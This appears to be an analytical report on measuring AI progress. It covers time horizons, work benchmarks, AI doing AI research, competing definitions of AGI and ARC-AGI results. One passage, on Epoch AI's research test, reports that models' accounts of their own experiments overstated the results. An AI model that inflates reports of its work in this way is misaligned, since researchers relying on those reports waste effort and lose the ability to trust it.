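Equal growth in the time horizon may also reflect unequal gains in ability, so an exponential trend in the horizon is not necessarily an exponential trend in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

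### Reliability over long tasks

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use for work that nobody checks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate an agent's horizon at higher success rates. Suppose it has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, and can't recover from a failure. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

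p(t) = 0.5^(t / h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log(0.8) / log(0.5), or about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate, as this model assumes, METR's 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The right-hand column of the table is calculated from a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons.

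| Time a person needs | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than the constant-rate model predicts. One explanation is that some kinds of task are much harder for it than others, whatever their length. It would then usually fail a short task of a hard kind but might complete a long one of an easy kind.

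In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a second attempt helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success, retrying each failed task once would raise the share of tasks completed from 50% to 75%. If only the mixed third has a 50% chance on each attempt, the share rises from 50% to 58%.

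This makes the 80% horizon a poor guide to any particular job. A user who learns from experience which kinds of work an agent handles well may get much better results than average. But on an unfamiliar kind of task, even a short one, the agent may fail every time.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions, results that a program can score, and no colleagues to deal with. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks do.

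### Tests of paid work

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so tests based on people's jobs are more relevant to it than software tasks are. In 2025 the company introduced GDPval, a test with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The model succeeds if they prefer its work or rate the two as equally good.

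That is a demanding standard for the quality of a document or spreadsheet, but the model normally receives the necessary files and a full description of the job at the start. A person at work often has to find out what the job is. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's earlier models on this test.

The company did publish results for other tests of professional work and computer use.

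| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks that work offline | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 42.7% | 63.9% |

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. This score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra completed. An agent can earn points for a half-finished form that the user still has to complete. The launch page has no scoring rule for Agents' Last Exam or AutomationBench, so those percentages could be either the share of tasks completed or an average that includes partial credit.

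Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, but still got less than half the available marks. The gains on Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld were smaller, though Astra was faster in OpenAI's simulations, taking about 40 minutes per OSWorld task compared with 75 for Sol.

People who use the models for real work disagree about how good they are. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, wrote enthusiastically about Astra after getting early access. It estimated that in two days, for $100, the model could do a job that would otherwise require hiring someone at $200 to $1,000 a day. The work included building benchmarks, managing budgets and collecting human ratings. Latent Space concluded that Astra could automate much of OpenAI's own AI engineering.

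A more systematic trial was less favourable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines the results of many benchmarks.

The trial is good evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks without being ready to replace someone in a job. Its standard was also closer to what an employer needs than partial credit. However, one research group's work can't represent the whole economy, and output below an employee's standard may still save an employee time.

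### AI doing AI research

AI companies are especially interested in agents that can do AI research, because better agents could help build their successors. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated the share of real tasks from its own researchers that agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

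Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on this work is probably no more than a few hours, much shorter than Astra's horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks.

The difference is larger still at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal data with an extrapolation from METR's results for the same models. The extrapolated 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, which he put at about 12 minutes. He also found that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, and he argued that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on benchmarks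 that are unlike real work.

The comparison helps correct the idea that an agent with a week-long horizon can do any week-long job. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If one in five tasks has missing information or is impossible as described, even a perfect agent can't get above 80%, and its 80% horizon may come out close to zero. METR tries to remove such tasks, but a laboratory's daily work is bound to contain some. Naam considers this objection in his article. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

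Despite the 12-minute figure, OpenAI's agents may still be useful for longer tasks. The large difference between types of work suggests that, as in GPT-5's results, the kind of task matters at least as much as its length.

Agents can also speed up research even when they don't work reliably on their own. If a researcher can quickly tell whether a result is good, several failed attempts may take less time than doing the work by hand. The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's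 own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is still more credible than a company's own claim, because METR saw the evidence and was free to share its main conclusions.

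Agents have done worst when they had to come up with good ideas or judge their value. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to the lack of automatic checks for such work, which also makes it hard to train a model to choose a research direction.

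Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. Models had to develop a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the problem.

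This was a single research problem, and a human researcher given the same assignment might also have failed. But the models' reports on their experiments overstated the results. A laboratory that relied on such reports could waste time and computation on methods that don't work, so researchers would still have to check the results themselves.

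## What "artificial general intelligence" means, and how GPT models fare under each definition

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has had more than one meaning from the start. An AI system that proves theorems but can't judge whether a research idea is worth pursuing may count as AGI under one definition and not under another.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. He meant systems that could match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and do almost any work that would otherwise need a human mind.

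In 2001, Ben Goertzel and other researchers were planning a book about machines with broad intelligence. By then, people were calling chess programs and spam filters "AI", so the group wanted a different name. They turned down "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" before Shane Legg, a recent master's graduate who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". This account comes from a Chinese article, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). The group learned of Gubrud's paper only around 2005, when he turned up in an online discussion.

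*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes both early definitions. Goertzel's book described AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve many kinds of complex problem and learn to solve new ones that it didn't know about when it was built. A machine meets Gubrud's definition by doing a person's work, but to meet the book's it must also be able to learn work that nobody prepared it for.

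### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter of 2018 is closer to Gubrud. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous" rules out a chatbot that needs a new instruction at every step. "Outperform" is stricter than Google's standard, which *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes as being at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. A system that exactly equalled people at every task would meet Google's definition but not OpenAI's.

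The charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a random person or an average.

It also doesn't specify how to count "most" work. In an economy with 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $90,000 each, a system that outperforms all the clerks and none of the engineers would cover 60% of the jobs but only a third of the work by wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a rule for counting. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer would hire it without knowing it was an AI. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, he would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

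If AGI is defined by performance at economically valuable work, the standard can also change as machines take over some of that work. Before electronic computers, companies paid people to do arithmetic all day, and that work lost nearly all its economic value once machines could do it cheaply. If AI has the same effect on other jobs, the work that remains valuable will be the work AI does badly.

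Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert at the University of Sydney, objects to the economic standard itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, she argues that it favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement, and that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Her objection is a good reason not to treat the charter as a definition of intelligence, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how AI will affect employment.

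Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't use the economic standard, but it is even harder to test because it specifies no tasks.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a scale. It rates a system on how well it performs and on whether it is narrow or general. A general system reaches a level if it meets the level's standard on most cognitive tasks.

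| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a Virtuoso narrow system. ChatGPT got the lowest general rating, "Emerging AGI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) says that systems from around 2024 were still at that level.

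Morris et al. judge a system by its results, whatever process produces them. The system doesn't have to be deployed, because showing that it can do the tasks is enough, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* explains. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, including social and artistic activities as well as paid work.

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a translation program is compared with people who know both languages. The choice of comparison group can change the rating. GPT-4's bar exam score would rate as Expert against a group made up largely of people who had failed before, but only as Competent against first-time candidates.

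The scale has no agreed list of tasks, so nobody can say exactly when a model has passed "most" of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticised the choice between narrow and general as too coarse, because a system that has mastered a third of all fields fits neither label well. They proposed five degrees of generality instead, as described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and produced a number. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, the critic of scaling, is one of the authors. The method has four steps:

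1. Take a list of human mental abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.
2. Choose ten broad abilities and give each one 10 points.
3. Divide the points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding rules, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback.
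4. Try the model on tasks for each narrow ability, award points and add them up.

A score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
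| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, at least 12 of them for handling images and sound: 4 for vision, 6 for hearing and speech, and 2 for working memory that involves images. GPT-4's zero for vision is questionable, because OpenAI had announced that the model could take images as input. Its zero for reasoning is also surprising, because it had reached the 88th percentile on the law school entrance exam. The scores come in whole points, so a partial ability can score zero.

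The zeros for storing long-term memories are easier to explain. These tests might ask the model to recall an address it was given earlier in the day, or the plot of a film it was shown a week before. Using GPT-4 or GPT-5 doesn't change its parameters, and a new conversation begins with an empty context window. Developers often compensate by putting a lot of text into the window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one won't work for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

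The scoring is harder when a model can keep written notes, as GPT-6 Astra can in Codex. An agent that looks up yesterday's shopping list in a file gives the right answer, although nothing in the model has changed. Whether it should get the points depends on whether the test measures the model alone or the model with its harness.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point, that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total and accept that other weights would be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%.

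Full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and many well-educated adults would fall short of that. The 57% score therefore doesn't mean a little over half of an ordinary person's ability.

### Profiles and learning efficiency

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, think earlier measures lack solid comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. They say the tests should be private, so that no model can have trained on them, and that an independent party should check both the tests and the results.

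The result is a profile rather than a total score, showing the percentage of people the system outperforms in each of ten faculties: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition.

Only about half of these overlap closely with the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. Speed makes up a tenth of their 2025 score, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately. The 2025 list has no separate heading for metacognition.

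One of their example profiles describes a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. A typical person would fall below the median in at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would score above the median in all ten. The real share would be larger because human abilities tend to go together.

Burnell and colleagues have not yet put the method into practice. The profiles they present describe imaginary systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

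The AI researcher François Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). In his view, a high score on a task shows little by itself, because developers can train a system to do well on it with enough data. He thinks the better measure is how little preparation a system needs to learn something new.

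### Four models compared

In the table, published results are in ordinary type, and estimates based on the evidence in earlier sections are in italics. A dash means the work that proposed the measure did not rate the model.

| Definition | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | *Not met* | *Not met* | *Not met* | *Not shown* |
| Levels of AGI | *Emerging at most* | Emerging, as part of ChatGPT | *At least Emerging* | *At least Emerging* |
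| Score out of 100 | *Below 27%* | 27% | 57% | – |
| DeepMind's profile | – | – | – | – |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | – | – | – | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a partial test |

The charter's definition has no official test. GPT-3 and GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time, and GPT-5 failed too many tasks lasting a few hours to outperform people at most jobs. Astra is much closer to that standard, but OpenAI's published results don't cover most kinds of work, and Astra scored less than half the available marks on AutomationBench.

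Astra's mathematics would probably rate as Virtuoso or better on the levels scale if judged as a narrow skill. Its general level depends on the tasks where it is weakest, and nobody has tested it on a representative set of tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 figure is for the testers' own harness. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

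The newer model does at least as well as the older one wherever the table allows a comparison. How far the models are from AGI depends on the definition, but there is no sign under any of the definitions that progress has stopped.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

For several years, the meaning of AGI also affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI insisted on a clause that let its board declare that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft would then lose its rights to any later technology. Huxiu reports that OpenAI wanted the clause because AGI would be too important for one company to control, but that the contract did not clearly define AGI.

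This gave OpenAI a financial interest in a low threshold for AGI, because declaring AGI early would free its best technology, and gave Microsoft a financial interest in a high one.

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a product can be profitable without being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which has earned billions. The test would also exclude an AGI that its makers gave away.

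Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI used a looser definition. Fletcher and Khan report that the suit claimed GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. Those models would not have come close to meeting the 2023 test.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of the company. From then on, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or until 2030, whichever came first.

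On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. On 27 April, they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

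When asked at the Astra launch whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Greg Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A year earlier, "Welcome to the AGI era" would have made people ask whether OpenAI was about to cut off its largest investor, but by September 2026 it no longer had that implication.

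### Is the term too vague to use?

Sam Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", because companies and individuals define it differently (reported in Newsio, 2025). Around the time of Astra's launch, he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said AGI was "sort of" here.

OpenAI's own executives have given different accounts of how close the company is to AGI. Huxiu notes that within about ten days, Altman said the company was not quite there, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it had come 80% of the way, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Without a shared definition, we can't tell whether they disagreed about the technology or only about what AGI means.

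Altman has a stake in the matter, as do his critics and competitors. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with him about the marketing but told Information Age that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues against the term without relying on anyone's motives. It cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that intelligence means nothing until someone specifies a domain of thought and action. Johnson applied similar reasoning to the model Astra. She does not think it has achieved AGI, because she sees no stable definition or measure that could settle the question.

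This is a strong argument against using "AGI" without explanation, but a weaker one against a definition that specifies the tasks and the people for comparison. A term can have several definitions and still be meaningful. For example, the US government publishes six different unemployment rates because someone who has given up looking for work is unemployed in one sense but not in another.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also treats AGI as a family of related concepts, and finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive comes from different definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues name several related concepts, including "Recursive AI", which can do all the research needed to build a better AI, and "Replacement AI", which does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. Either could arrive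 before or after human-level AI. A government worried about runaway progress would want to watch for Recursive AI, while one planning for mass unemployment would be more concerned with Replacement AI.

Precise definitions are also easier to criticise and improve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) judges definitions of AGI against explicit criteria. It gives the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues a high mark for fixing the ten abilities in advance, because nobody can then drop one after seeing a model's results. It gives only a partial mark on another criterion, because the definition doesn't state whether a model may rely on a person to prompt it.

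Dhar and colleagues argue that no fixed list of tasks stays representative for long. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot to excel at handball and badminton, then finds it can't play polo. Any list therefore needs updating, which gives developers and critics a chance to change it in their own favour.

Having several definitions also lets a company choose the one its model already meets. Publishing the criteria beforehand helps by preventing people from adjusting them to fit the result, but it doesn't ensure that the criteria are good. For example, the research firm Forrester published its own in August 2025 and declared 13 months later that Astra met them, making it "competent AGI". However, Forrester's competent stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a strange standard for general intelligence. It is also very different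 from the Competent level of Morris et al.

Altman prefers to talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" rather than whether OpenAI has reached AGI. He is right that nothing special has to happen on the day a model crosses a threshold. But defining "superintelligence" also requires specifying the tasks and the people to compare the model with, so changing the word doesn't solve the problem he complained about.

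## Whether the models can learn something new

The ARC-AGI tests grew out of François Chollet's view that intelligence is a matter of how efficiently a system learns something new.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet set out this view in a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence". His argument has four steps:

1. Developers can buy skill. With enough training data or built-in human knowledge, they can make a system that is excellent at chess and can do nothing else.
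2. A high score may therefore show how well the developers prepared the system, and not how well it copes with anything new.
3. Intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. The more intelligent system masters a wider range of unfamiliar tasks with less built-in knowledge and less practice.
4. A test of intelligence therefore needs tasks that neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for.

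The third step is a definition, and people can reject it. Someone who needs a contract translated has no reason to care how much data the translator needed to learn the skill. The first two steps are harder to dispute, and they matter whenever a system has to do something its developers didn't foresee.

Chollet built a set of puzzles to match, now called ARC-AGI-1. Here is an invented one in the same style. R, B and G stand for red, blue and grey squares, and dots stand for empty squares.

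```
Example 1            Example 2            Question
R . .     . . .      R . B     R . .      R B . B
. . B  →  . . .      G . .  →  G . .      . . . .  →  ?
. . .     R . B      . . .     . . B      G . . B

. . . .
```

The first example suggests that every square drops to the bottom row. The second rules that out, because the grey square stays in mid-air and the red one rests on top of it. A rule that fits both is that red and blue squares fall until something stops them, while grey squares never move. The answer is then:

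```
. . . .
R . . .
G . . B
. B . B
```

In the last column, one blue square lands on another, which neither example shows. People can work this out because they know how falling objects behave. The puzzles assume only this kind of knowledge, such as simple geometry and the fact that objects persist, which children usually have by age four. Each real puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next.

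### From GPT-3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The table shows OpenAI's scores on the three versions of the test. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the testers' own harness, and a dash means no score is given here.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Near 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| o3, preview version | 75.7% to 87.5% | – | – |
| o3, as released | 53% | 2.9% | – |
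| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 95.8% | 70.3% |

For years, making the models larger hardly improved their results on the puzzles. Even the crude program that won a 2020 contest did better than GPT-4o. It solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations.

The preview of o3 changed this in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written by Chollet for the foundation that runs the tests, reports a score of 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The second score was only 12 points higher and took 172 times as much computation. The foundation later estimated that the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

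Chollet called the result a breakthrough. In his view, earlier GPT models stored millions of small procedures and could fetch one that matched the prompt, but couldn't combine them into a new one. He thought o3 overcame this by searching through possible chains of thought for one that solved the puzzle. This was speculation, since OpenAI had published few details, but the scores do support his conclusion that enlarging GPT-4 would not have been enough. He did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

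OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released version, which OpenAI had not trained directly on those puzzles, scored 53% at its medium setting. The released version was also a different model and used less computation, so the drop doesn't show how much the practice had helped.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. They take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the puzzles in the first version. The released version of o3 scored under 3%, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% little more than a year later.

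### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The AI is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

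The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it finishes, an AI gets

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. This penalises an AI that tries everything until something works, but reasoning between moves is free.

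In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Many of the others did not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

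### What GPT-6 Astra did

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at every level of reasoning effort on 55 games that the foundation keeps off the internet.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
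| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort in the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it could finish a game.

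Astra was much less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation had paid its human testers less than $20 per game. Chollet's definition is about how much experience a learner needs, so the action count is the fairer test of his idea, though an employer might care more about the cost.

Astra also kept unusually precise notes, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Here 8 and 10 are the colours of moving parts, and the changes must happen in that order. Another note lists which cell to click for each operation. These notes separate the rules of the game from the current position, so the model can plan several moves ahead without trying them.

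In a third harness, which let it write and run code, Astra went further. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for the rules of combat and a third to predict where patrols would move. It then wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this result can't be compared directly with theirs.

In ARC Prize results from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and became the first model to reach 100% with the provider's harness. Mowshowitz quotes these results in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (2026).

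### Why the harness makes such a difference

A reasoning model produces private reasoning before its visible reply. The standard harness discards this reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes in the reply. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol spent much of its time working out the same game again. In a long game, the harness also deletes the oldest moves to save space.

The provider's harness uses two features of OpenAI's products. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the history with a summary. On the runs that Astra completed in both harnesses, the provider's harness used 49% fewer tokens and was more than three times as fast.

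Forgetting may also explain why the table shows Astra doing better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. With private reasoning turned off, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Astra's 99.9% needed a better model as well as a better harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the provider's harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points, so the harness clearly matters a great deal. But the headline goes too far, because the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 13.3% to 38.3%, even on the public games, which are easier.

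TNW also rightly points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The standard harness is best for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The provider's harness shows what the model can do as people normally use it. It also allows a fairer comparison with people, since the human testers could remember their own thoughts and the harness contains no advice about the games.

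*ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness with such advice, which researchers at Duke University developed using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. Part of the skill came from the people who designed the harness.

General harnesses may help other companies' models as much as OpenAI's. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 99.95%. The result would be less impressive if it came from the public games, because harness designers can study those beforehand.

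### Does each test fall because developers aim at it?

It took about five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, little more than a year on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Critics could say that developers learn to beat each new test, which is what Chollet warned about when he argued that enough training data can raise a system's scores without making it better at learning.

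Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, accept part of this. They believe that models have overfitted to the first two tests, meaning that they learned features of these puzzles that don't help elsewhere. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising answers, but the secret puzzles resemble the public ones. A developer could have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Nearly every new puzzle would then resemble one the model had already seen.

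Their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles use. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had done this deliberately or how much it had helped.

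ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder. Its designers made the secret games different from the public ones and check that a program for one game can't easily be adapted to another. OpenAI states in a footnote to its launch results that its harness settings don't specifically target the test. Astra's training could still have included many similar games.

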